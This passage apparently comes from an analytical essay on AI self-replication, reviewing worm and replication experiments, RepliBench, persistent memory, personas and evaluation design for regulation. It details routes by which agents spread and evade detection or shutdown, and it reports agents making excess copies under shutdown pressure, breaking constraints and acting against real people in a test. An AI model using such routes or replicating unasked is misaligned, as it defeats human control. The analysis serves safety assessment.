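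The copies in the main runs also lacked a model of their own. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous experiments, so all the copies sent their requests to a shared pool outside the simulated network. The 62% figure therefore measures how far the framework spread without a model, which doesn't meet the Fudan definition. The researchers tested full copying separately, with real GPUs and with the agent in full control of the target from the start. With special tools for installing the model, the agent got it running and started a copy that used it in 69% of 32 attempts. On the same machines, it started a copy without a local model in 94% of attempts, so installing a working model was the harder part.

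The paper compares the worm's performance with and without a standard public toolkit for security testing. The worm gained full control in 45% of attempts with the toolkit and 46% without it, so the toolkit made almost no difference.

There is no similar figure for the planning and reviewing requests, the phases or the memory. The case for them rests on what the researchers saw during development, when the model soon lost track of its goal if it had one general instruction and free use of the tools. That is plausible for a small model, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes, or whether a simpler framework would have done nearly as well.

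There is better evidence that scaffolding can add information. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, so its weights could not have contained the published descriptions. When the framework gave the model those descriptions, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Success still depended on the model's ability to use them.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

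Guan and colleagues conclude that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint". The Claude results seem to show the opposite, partly because the two systems struggled with different parts of the task. The Toronto worm had tools for copying itself, so it did that easily, but it often failed to break in. Opus 4 always broke in but could rarely finish the copy with only a command line.

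Looking only at what happened after the agent had full control makes the studies a little easier to compare:

| Model | Scaffolding | Working copies after gaining full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | One agent, one command-line tool | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two agents in Codex CLI | 9 of 30 (30%) |
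| Qwen3.6-27B | Two agents in Qwen Code CLI | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Model in the Toronto worm | Framework with special copying tools | 22 of 32 (69%) |

A small model with specialised tools did far better than Opus 4 with one general tool, and not much worse than Opus 4.6. This fits the idea that scaffolding can substitute for some model ability, and that a stronger model needs less of it. Coding benchmark results also fit this idea, since newer Claude models score about the same in a very simple framework as in a large one.

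But neither study set out to test this, and the rows of the table differ in many ways besides the model and the scaffolding. The groups used different machines and copied models of different sizes. Palisade counted a run as a success when the new model answered, while the Toronto group also required the new agent to start. Nobody ran the Toronto model with a single command-line tool on the same task, or Opus 4.6 in the Toronto framework. If Opus 4.6 did much better in that framework, stronger models would benefit from scaffolding too, even though they can manage without it.

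The Claude rows don't have this problem, because only the model changed. A framework that was nearly useless for replication with one model was enough for a model released nine months later. The Toronto result is weaker evidence, but it suggests that special tools can also give a model the ability to replicate without any change to its weights. In the running case, the web firm's system could gain this ability without any training by the firm, which could either install a better framework around its current model or keep the old framework and enter the name of a newer model in the settings.

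### How many attempts a copy needs

Whether replication leads to continuing spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts and each attempt has probability *p* of producing another working copy that can do the same. The average number of new copies per copy is then

*R* = *n* × *p*

If *R* is above 1, each generation is larger on average than the one before. If it is below 1, the generations shrink and the spread dies out.

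Palisade measured a success rate of about 6% against the third target (6 of 94 runs), and about the same for the largest Qwen model when the agents had to launch the next attack themselves (2 of 32 runs). At *p* = 0.06, each copy needs at least 17 attempts to produce more than one new copy on average, since *R* is 0.96 with 16 attempts and 1.02 with 17. At a success rate of 19% it needs six attempts, at 33% four and at 81% two.

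Even 17 attempts per copy would barely be enough to sustain the spread. A copy that makes 17 attempts still has a 35% chance of producing no successors (0.94¹⁷ ≈ 0.35), so a line that starts from a single copy would eventually die out about 96% of the time. Someone who launched many copies at once would have a much better chance of starting a lasting spread.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

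- Every attempt has the same chance of success, in every generation.
- The result of one attempt tells us nothing about the result of another.
- There are always enough suitable machines within reach.
- Nobody removes a copy before it has made all its attempts.

None of these holds very well in practice. In the Toronto network, the worm gained full control of the easiest machine in all 15 attempts, but of one of the hardest in only one of 54 attempts. Results on different machines are also related, because a company that has fixed a flaw on one machine has probably fixed it on the others. And 17 attempts in a row would take 14 hours at about 50 minutes each, roughly the pace of Palisade's four-machine chain. If somebody shuts the copy down after eight attempts, *R* falls to 0.48.

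The projected number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator from Palisade in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. After 16 rounds, or 12 hours, there are 1.81¹⁶ copies, which is about 13,000.

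According to The Decoder, Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. The figure is also doubtful because the simulation seems to give every generation Opus's success rate. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen, so the second generation would have run on Qwen and succeeded much less often.

### Undefended targets and visible transfers

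Outside experts have mostly accepted the results of both studies but doubt that they would carry over to real networks. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University calls the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". Every machine in the test network had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Palisade's servers also lacked the defences a company would normally have.

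Both groups acknowledge this. Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws and adapt to them, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection. In their view, the limits of the test network don't affect the finding that such a worm can work. That is a fair defence of the claim that such a worm is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one to take over 62% of a well-defended network.

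Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in, and that AI systems are getting better at breaking in anyway. The copying results apply more widely, since an agent that already has legitimate access faces much the same installation problems. But a real defender could also interrupt the copying. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the lab would be finding reachable servers with powerful GPUs and a flaw the agent can use. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs at present.

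The other common criticism, which Hintze also raises, is about the size of language models. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving a large model around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes.

Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle but expect it to be difficult, because companies that work with AI move large model files all the time. The agents also transferred and configured the model differently from run to run, so defenders can't look for one fixed pattern. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to notice an intrusion. This last comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because the 10 days is a median over all kinds of intrusions, many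 far less conspicuous than a huge transfer followed by a GPU running at full load.

The Toronto design avoids many of the large transfers because most machines receive only the framework, but those machines have to keep sending requests to the ones that run the model. The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. That gives defenders time to react. The worm left obvious traces as well, but Guan and colleagues had deliberately given it no means of hiding them, and a criminal would include one.

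Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks, rather than a powerful model roaming the internet. If he is right, the people most likely to build a dangerous replicating system do not train models. They can take a published model and a public framework, as Palisade did, so a ban on training would not apply to them.

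However, breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, whether or not an AI system does it. A rule about replication would make more difference in a case like the web firm's, where the agent has permission to use the second server. The critics' objections are also weaker there, because the agent doesn't have to get past any defences and a large transfer between two of the firm's own servers would look like ordinary work.

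## What persistent memory adds, and replication that copies no model

The web firm gave its agent a folder for notes, along with a command line and a password. The experiments described so far show little about how much such a folder helps. The Fudan system had no lasting memory. Copies of the Toronto worm shared what they learned, but Guan and colleagues did not measure how much this helped. Zhou and Freeman measured something close to this in their study at Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026.

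### How an agent uses its notes

Because inference leaves the weights unchanged, a model's only information about earlier events comes from the text that the framework sends it. Within a session, the framework sends the conversation so far. When the session ends or the conversation exceeds the context window, that text is lost unless the agent has saved it.

Persistent memory lets an agent keep information from one session to the next. The framework gives the model a folder for notes and describes it in the standing instructions. The model can propose writing to a file there as it would propose any other action. At the start of the next session, the framework includes the main notes file in its first message to the model. If the notes are too long to include, the agent searches them and reads only the parts it needs.

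Suppose the web firm's agent spends 40 minutes discovering that the second server works only with an older version of some package, and saves a one-line note about it in its folder. The next day, a new session reads the note and skips the search. If the agent later sets itself up on a third server and copies the folder there, the new copy has the note too. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The note works the same way for the model whether an earlier copy or an employee wrote it.

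Notes matter most for long tasks. A job that takes several days produces more text than any context window can hold, and an agent without notes would keep repeating failed attempts. But if the agent records the wrong package as the cause of a failure, every later session and every copy starts with that mistake until one of them checks it.

### Notes from one generation to the next

Zhou and Freeman tested whether small models could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, the stage at which many of Palisade's replication attempts failed. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the set-up. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, had to install another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware. These included a small circuit board for robotics, a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card. Their processors,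 operating systems and drivers differ, so a fixed script that works on one will often fail on another. The agent succeeded on eight of the nine.

When an agent failed or got stuck, a framework called Memento started a new one and gave it the notes of its predecessors, including the errors they had seen and the approaches they had tried. The researchers ran six generations of agents. Those in the first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and those in later generations between 61% and 84%.

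Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the 84% as the success rate of a later generation, not as the share of tasks that any agent had completed by then. If so, extra attempts alone can't explain the increase, because an agent without notes would still have a 45% chance however many others had tried before it. Extra attempts would produce a similar rise only in the chance that at least one agent succeeds, which is about 70% for two agents without notes (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70) and 83% for three.

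Advice from a stronger model was less useful than notes. The researchers let Qwen3.5-9B ask Claude Opus 4.8 for help. According to 量子位, this made no difference because the small model couldn't work out what to ask when something complicated went wrong. Notes avoid this problem because the next agent receives them without having to ask.

A small model also seems able to write good enough notes. *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution* separates the ability to improve an agent's memory, tools and instructions from the ability to use those improvements. Edits by Qwen3.5-9B helped about as much as edits by a Claude model. So an agent running on a small open-weight model could build up useful experience without help from a stronger one.

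The earlier calculation of how many attempts a copy needs assumed the same chance of success in every generation. But copies that inherit notes could do better over time, at least on machines similar to those their predecessors dealt with. The notes would be very useful across thousands of identical devices, but a note about a Mac is of little use on a robotics board.

The sample clause does not cover the improvement from 45% to 84%, because nobody trained anything. A regulator who compared the first generation's weights with the sixth's would find them identical.

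### Which model did the work, and which did it copy?

Zhou and Freeman tested the whole process in a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They placed a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, get in, transfer a model and the framework, start the model, check that it worked, and continue from there. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Excluding the starting machine, it reached 34 of a possible 35. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

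With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. A more important limitation is that the worm did not copy the model that directed it. GLM-5.2 made the decisions, but it installed Llama 3.1 8B. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the simulated devices were too small for it. If the researchers had switched off that server, the worm would have lost the model directing it on every machine at once.

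The same is true of the hardware test, where Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama. The difference matters less there because the two models are nearly the same size, so an agent that can get one running can probably get the other running too. Llama 3.1 may be somewhat easier to install because it is older and more has been written about how to do it. GLM-5.2, by contrast, could not have put itself on any of the eight devices.

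Zhou and Freeman call the result "end to end replication", and it includes every step. But it isn't self-replication in the Fudan sense, because the installed model cannot do what the original does. The result resembles Palisade's experiment, in which Claude Opus installed Qwen.

### Fifteen television boxes

A worm without a central server would need a model capable enough to do the copying and small enough to run on the infected devices. Zhou and Freeman therefore tested whether cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 GB of memory and handled two of the model's layers (the successive stages of calculation that text passes through). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

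At that speed, a 300-token reply takes about 13 minutes. An agent that needs 30 replies, roughly as many as the longer Fudan runs used, would spend more than six hours on writing alone. That fits the researchers' estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If the number doubled every three days with nothing to stop it, a single infected device would become two million in about two months.

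Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, reached roughly two million devices at its peak. 量子位 reports a calculation by the researchers that a network of this size could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as 40 high-end data center chips. That total requires 0.6 tokens a second per copy, but at the measured rate of 0.39, 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000 tokens a second.

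Real networks would probably be slower than the one in the experiment, where all 15 boxes were on the same local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, and a group spread over several households would have to pass every token through slower connections. If each box holds a different part of the model, unplugging one also stops the whole group until another box takes over its share.

This was a test of inference, not replication, because the researchers rather than an agent divided up the model and installed it. It shows that a lack of data center hardware would not rule out a worm that carries its own model.

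Models that fit on a single cheap device are far weaker. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a home computer with 4 GB of memory and letting it control three devices. The model sent a command to switch on a garage light, which was not one of the three and did not exist. A mistake like that is harmless when controlling lights, but it would ruin most attempts at replication.

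### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued on X that the study did not support its headline and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his main complaints: the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so nobody needed a password to get in.

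He is right that nothing in the study replicated itself, at least by the Fudan definition. He is also right about the open machines. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the devices required no login, and they treat the success rate as an upper bound for that reason. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps missing.

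How far the real rate falls below that bound depends on how many devices are open to attackers. Kimwolf's size suggests very many are. That also weakens the case for worrying about AI in particular, because an ordinary program can get into an unprotected device just as well. The model would add the ability to install software on devices the worm's author had not prepared for.

The complaint about instructions is weaker, because Zhou and Freeman were testing capability, not propensity. The point about the testing software is harder to judge. Every worm needs somebody to release it, so it doesn't matter that the researchers launched the first program. But if their software also launched each later copy, the model did not perform that step, and the result is weaker than it looks.

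Much of the disagreement is about the forecast rather than the experiments. Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on these tests would still have to do the same work at the speed of a group of TV boxes. An internet provider could also notice a TV box sending out several gigabytes, the size of even a compressed model. Better security would help too, and Britain already bans weak default passwords on such devices.

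According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised objections similar to Kurtzer's, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Both reactions are reasonable, because the study shows that most of the parts exist but that nobody has yet put them together in one small model.

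### Agents that consist mostly of text

All of these experiments involve moving a model onto new hardware, which is slow and easy to notice. Many agents don't need to move their model, because it runs on a provider's server and can stay there.

OpenClaw, the public agent framework mentioned earlier, is a good example. People run it on their own computers as a personal assistant. The framework is the same for everyone, and many users choose the same hosted model. One user's agent differs from another's in a few text files that describe its character, its standing instructions, its user and what it has learned so far. These files come to about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte. The weights would take about 22 hours to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and the text files would take a few thousandths of a second.

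For example, a user might run an agent on a laptop with a hosted model. The laptop is off at night, so the user asks the agent to set itself up on a rented server as well and gives it access to an account with a hosting company. The agent orders a small server, which needs no graphics processor because the model runs elsewhere. It installs OpenClaw from the public download page, copies its text files to the server along with the key that lets the user's software send requests to the model provider, and starts OpenClaw. When the user writes to the new agent, it answers with the same name, manner and memories as the old one.

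There are now two agents, and they will slowly diverge. If the user tells the one on the laptop about a change of plan, the one on the server won't have that information unless they share their notes. If the user instead deletes the one on the laptop, it would be more natural to say the agent has moved.

This is harmless, because the user asked for it, pays for it, and can end it by cancelling the server or the key. The hosting company and the model provider each sold an ordinary service. Nobody trained anything, so the sample clause doesn't apply. The agent acquired a resource when it ordered the server, but the clause covers this only if somebody trained the model to acquire resources. A developer who trains a model to make purchases for its users may come closer to breaking the clause than one whose model can copy itself, which the drafter probably didn't intend.

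### Personality self-replicators

An argument from March 2026 extends this case to "personality self-replicators", OpenClaw-style agents that would copy their text files without a user's request, and whose copies would do the same.

The most common objections to the experiments with weights would not apply to such an agent. It would have no large files to transfer, so it could not be detected by that traffic. It could run on almost any rented server, so the shortage of machines with powerful graphics processors would not limit it. It could also use the best hosted models, which no one outside the provider can download. A replicator that carries its own weights can use only models that fit on the machines it finds.

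Older test results suggest that replicating without copying a model avoids a real difficulty. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven leading models on RepliBench in 2025, the models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, including navigating cloud providers' websites. They struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep their access. An agent made of text would still have to keep its access, but installing a public framework is much easier than installing a large model.

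In exchange, the copy depends on a model provider, a host and a source of money, and losing any of them stops it. The provider is the most obvious place to intervene, because it can cancel the API key. If all the copies use the same key, cancelling it stops them all at once, whereas a worm on TV boxes would have no central off switch.

Several things could make the switch less effective. Copies with separate accounts would look much like other OpenClaw users, so the provider would first have to work out which accounts belong to them. An agent could also change providers in the framework's settings. It might then behave differently, because the same text files will not produce quite the same character in every model, but it would keep running. It could also rent a machine and run an open-weight model there, and then it would not need a model provider. That would be more expensive and bring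 back the large download, although the weights could come from a public website instead of the previous copy.

Money is a stricter limit than it may seem. Say that a copy costs *c* dollars a month to run and earns *e*. If *e* is less than *c*, it stops when its savings are gone. If *e* is more than *c*, it can start another copy every

*s* / (*e* − *c*) months,

where *s* is the cost of starting one. Suppose that a server costs $10 a month and the model $60, and that a new copy needs one month's expenses in advance. A copy that earns $80 a month then needs seven months to pay for a successor, while one that earns $140 needs only one. These amounts are invented, but they show that small differences in income have a large effect on the speed of the spread. Copies that all offer the same service would also compete with one another and drive their income down.

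In the rented-server case, the user pays. A personality self-replicator would have to get money from a supporter, a job or theft. The argument so far describes something that could happen, and each step is ordinary. But a successful move to one rented server does not show whether an agent could keep up the whole cycle for months, without anyone's help and with providers trying to stop it.

### Personas that spread through people

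Personas have already spread in a different way, through people copying them. *Persona self replication experiment* mentions the "Spiral personas" of 2025, which Adele Lopez analysed in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. These were characters that a chatbot took on in conversation, many of them associated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They persuaded users to run prompts that brought up the same character in new conversations on the same weights.

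This wave is the best available evidence on whether a provider can stop something that consists only of text from spreading. OpenAI first trained its models not to support such "awakened" personas, and later rerouted suspicious conversations. These measures suppressed the spread, even though the prompts are still available and some users still miss the personas they lost. But OpenAI controlled the model that most of these personas depended on. It could not have done the same to a persona running on published weights, because it can't retrain a model on somebody else's computer.

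The experiment in *Persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, used fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, while copying an OpenClaw folder does not. The results therefore don't show that a persona can spread through text files alone.

Someone could fine-tune an open-weight model on a persona's past conversations until the model behaves like that persona without any prompt. This is training, and its purpose is to make another copy of the persona, but it is doubtful that the sample clause applies. The clause forbids training a model so that "the model replicate itself", and this model has learned to imitate a character, not to make copies of anything. A regulator could argue that the persona replicates, but the clause mentions only models. If an agent ordered the fine-tuning from an online service on its own initiative, there might not even be a person with the relevant objective.

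### Whether a copy without weights counts

The answer depends on the definition, and above all on where the model runs.

| Case | Self-replication, in Pan and colleagues | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 installs Llama on simulated devices | No, because the copies depend on a separate server and Llama is a different model | No, because the researchers supplied the machines |
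| An agent sets itself up on a rented server and keeps using a hosted model | Not as the group applied its definition | No, because the user pays |
| An agent does the same but also installs and runs its own open-weight model there | Yes | No, because the user pays |
| A personality self-replicator pays its own way and copes with obstacles | Not as the group applied its definition | Yes on the broad wording, no on the stricter one |
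| A Spiral persona spreads through prompts | No, because users do the copying | No, for the same reason |

The rented-server agent clearly meets three of the four Fudan conditions. It does the work itself, the copy is running, and the copy can do whatever the original can, including make another copy. The remaining condition is that the copy must keep running if the original stops. The copy passes if "the original" means only the installation on the laptop, since it carries on when someone closes the laptop. Pan and colleagues took the original to include the model on the provider's server, and on that view the copy fails because both agents depend on the same server.

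This definition of self-replication makes sense for studying loss of control, where it matters whether anyone can still switch the system off. But it oddly excludes a thousand personality self-replicators that pay for themselves and keep multiplying, while including a single weak model that copies its folder from one container to another.

The table's broad wording for autonomous replication and adaptation comes from Kinniment and colleagues and does not require an agent to have its own weights. The stricter threshold in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* requires this, so an agent on a hosted model would not meet it. RepliBench allows for such agents with an "API only" case. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model.

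A rule that defined replication as copying weights would therefore miss both the rented-server agent and the personality self-replicator. A rule that covered every running copy of an agent would apply to anyone who sets up an assistant on a second computer. The harmless and worrying cases use the same text files and framework, but they differ in who asked for the copy, who pays for it and whether anyone can still turn it off.

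## Testing a model in the form in which it will be used

A rule that depends on whether a system can replicate needs a test that can determine this. Suppose a regulator asks an assessor to certify the coding model from the running case before the company publishes it. The assessor has to combine the model with an agent framework, tools and perhaps memory, then test whether the assembled system can copy itself.

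Testing a model in the form in which it will be used requires deciding what counts as replication, which frameworks to use, whether the agent may keep notes and start other agents, how much effort to put into getting the agent to succeed, how many trials to run, and how to score partial successes and refusals. A poor choice on any of these can make a capable system look harmless.

### Fixing the definition

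Tests with similar names measure different things. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five command-line tasks. The agent had to copy its own code within a folder, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

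In SOCK, "its own code" means the agent's program, not the weights. The test machines had about 1 GB of disk space by default, which is too little even for Qwen3-0.6B (about 1.2 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter). A pass is therefore weak evidence about replication in the Fudan sense, but stronger evidence about replication by OpenClaw-style agents, which consist mostly of text files.

SOCK's overall score is also a poor basis for a rule, because it combines success with speed, stealth and use of resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and exceeded its resource budget on two of them. A cap of 50 on this score would block Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allow Gemini 2.5 Pro.

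The Fudan definition is a sensible main test for a model whose weights the company is about to publish. The assessor should separately record any copies that depend on somebody else's server.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose a broader definition and divided it into parts. Its researchers asked what an agent would need in order to replicate in the wild, then split each need until the pieces were small enough to test. The result was *RepliBench*, with 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover four domains:

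- **Obtaining resources**, for example signing up for a cloud account with simulated email and text-message checks
- **Obtaining weights**, by getting them out of servers with security of varying strength
- **Replicating onto new computers**, including a task in which each copy must be able to make another
- **Persistence**, meaning that the agent keeps its access to those computers for long periods

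The benchmark scores success within ten tries, written pass@10. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when Black and colleagues counted only the hardest variants. These scores make the model seem more reliable than it is, because a pass@10 of 50% on a single task requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt. The measure suits a safety test, since anyone who wants a copy can keep trying, but it doesn't describe how an agent usually performs.

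The models mainly struggled with identity checks, realistic defences around weights, and setting up lasting deployments from scratch. Every model failed a task in which the agent had to get past a bank-style identity check using a generated selfie and a matching identity card.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models did best at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to replicate onto new machines and keep their access.

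Those models are now more than a year old. Newer models may have improved most at the copying stage, as the jump from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests suggests.

### Parts and wholes

According to the announcement of AISI's *RepliBench*, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but a model that can do them all may still not manage the whole process of replication.

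Suppose replication takes four stages, and a model has a 6.7% chance of success per attempt at each, so that it scores 50% on each stage when allowed ten attempts. An agent that gets one attempt at each stage completes the chain about once in 50,000 tries (0.067⁴ ≈ 0.00002). If it can try each stage ten times before moving on, it completes the chain about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The component scores are the same in both cases, and only an end-to-end test would show which figure is closer to the agent's actual success rate. The small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests failed in this way.

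A model's failure on one component rules out replication only if every route to replication needs that component. An agent doesn't need to pass an identity check if its user already has a cloud account. It also doesn't need to steal weights that are on a public website. Air and colleagues report that some agents in Palisade's experiments worked this out for themselves and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine as the task assumed. RepliBench mainly covers the case in which a model escapes from its developer and has to support itself. A model could fail that test and still copy itself at the web firm, where an employee supplies the password.

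This also explains an apparent conflict in the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies. Two of these, the Fudan study and RepliBench, covered autonomous replication. They rated the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Because the two results were opposite, the overall rating under their rules was "speculative".

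The two studies are compatible because they tested different routes to replication. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its rating does not apply to the 2026 experiments. An assessor should test the route that users are most likely to enable from end to end, and use component tests to check which other routes are still blocked.

End-to-end tests are also limited, because a fully realistic one would let an agent spend real money and enter strangers' machines. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. In 2026, during an AISI cyber test, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest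 cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work.

Such precautions are necessary, but they affect the results. An agent on a closed network can't look up an error message or download a missing package. A failure for that reason wouldn't happen on the web firm's server. The assessor can reduce the problem by putting local copies of the usual package libraries and manuals inside the test network.

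### Copies that nobody requested

In the tests so far, the agent is told to replicate, or at least to perform a step of replication. A certificate might also need to cover what an agent does when nobody has asked for copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a program for starting, stopping and counting copies of a service across many machines. In the first scenario, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service and the agent had to keep it available. Neither set of instructions mentioned making copies. The researchers tested 21 models, counting three of them twice (with and without extended reasoning), and gave each ten trials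 per scenario.

They recorded whether the agent made at least one copy and whether it made more than the task required, which they call overuse.

| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: overuse | Shutdown: made a copy | Shutdown: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
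| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the overload scenario, 14 of the 21 models made too many copies at least once, and in the shutdown scenario 11 did. A model's behaviour in one scenario did not reliably predict its behaviour in the other. Qwen2.5-72B was among the worst under overload but never made too many copies under the threat of shutdown, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. An assessor who ran only one scenario could have certified either model as restrained, depending on which scenario it was.

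The study by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that agents misjudge how many copies a job needs, but much weaker evidence about whether they would try to spread for their own reasons. Its conclusion that more than half of the agents show a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" is too strong. Engineers normally add copies when a service is overloaded, and here that took one command, which Kubernetes carried out. In the shutdown scenario, the agent could hardly do its job without starting new instances. The copies of hosted models contained only the agent's software, which kept sending requests to the provider. AISI, which had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, reported no evidence of models replicating spontaneously.

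In a more worrying variation on the first scenario, the researchers added an instruction not to consume any of the cluster's resources, which ruled out making copies. o4-mini then made a copy in 20% of trials, down from 90%. According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped completely. That is true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the paper's table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials. When the researchers also threatened to shut down an agent that failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. They interpret this as survival pressure overriding a constraint, but the difference is a single trial out of ten.

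*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same shutdown scenario and also separates the ability to replicate from the ability to respond correctly under pressure. For the coding model, the assessor could include one or two ordinary jobs in which copies would help, such as keeping a website fast, and count how many copies of itself the agent makes. An employee at the web firm could get extra copies by assigning such a job, without mentioning replication.

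### Choosing frameworks

An assessor needs to test the model in more than one framework. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading public frameworks, all using GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best framework solved 147 problems, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all of them. Anyone who had tested only the best framework would have concluded that the model could not solve the other 37. That gap is large, though some of it may be due to luck, since a second run in the same framework can also solve new problems.

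Strong models should also be tested in the framework in which they will be used. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from structured frameworks on the harder questions in GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require tools. Changing the framework moved its accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that frameworks would matter less as models improved, as coding benchmarks suggest. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, AISI found that the best public frameworks raised success by almost 40% over a basic loop in late 2024. The gap has narrowed since, but AISI can't tell whether that will last.

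More elaborate frameworks are not always better, either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A reasonable selection of frameworks to test would therefore include a bare loop with a command line, the best public coding frameworks, and any framework the company recommends to its users.

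The choice also depends on whether the certificate covers a model or a deployed system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different frameworks rank models. Similarity scores ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. The paper recommends using several frameworks to judge a model, whereas someone judging a deployed system can treat the framework as part of what is being measured. The company's model needs to be tested in several frameworks because users will put it into many. The web firm needs to test only the system on its own server.

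Zhang and colleagues used one minimal framework for every model, so that differences in behaviour would come from the models. That is the right design for comparing models, but it can't show what any of them could do with better support.

### Notes, sub-agents and effort

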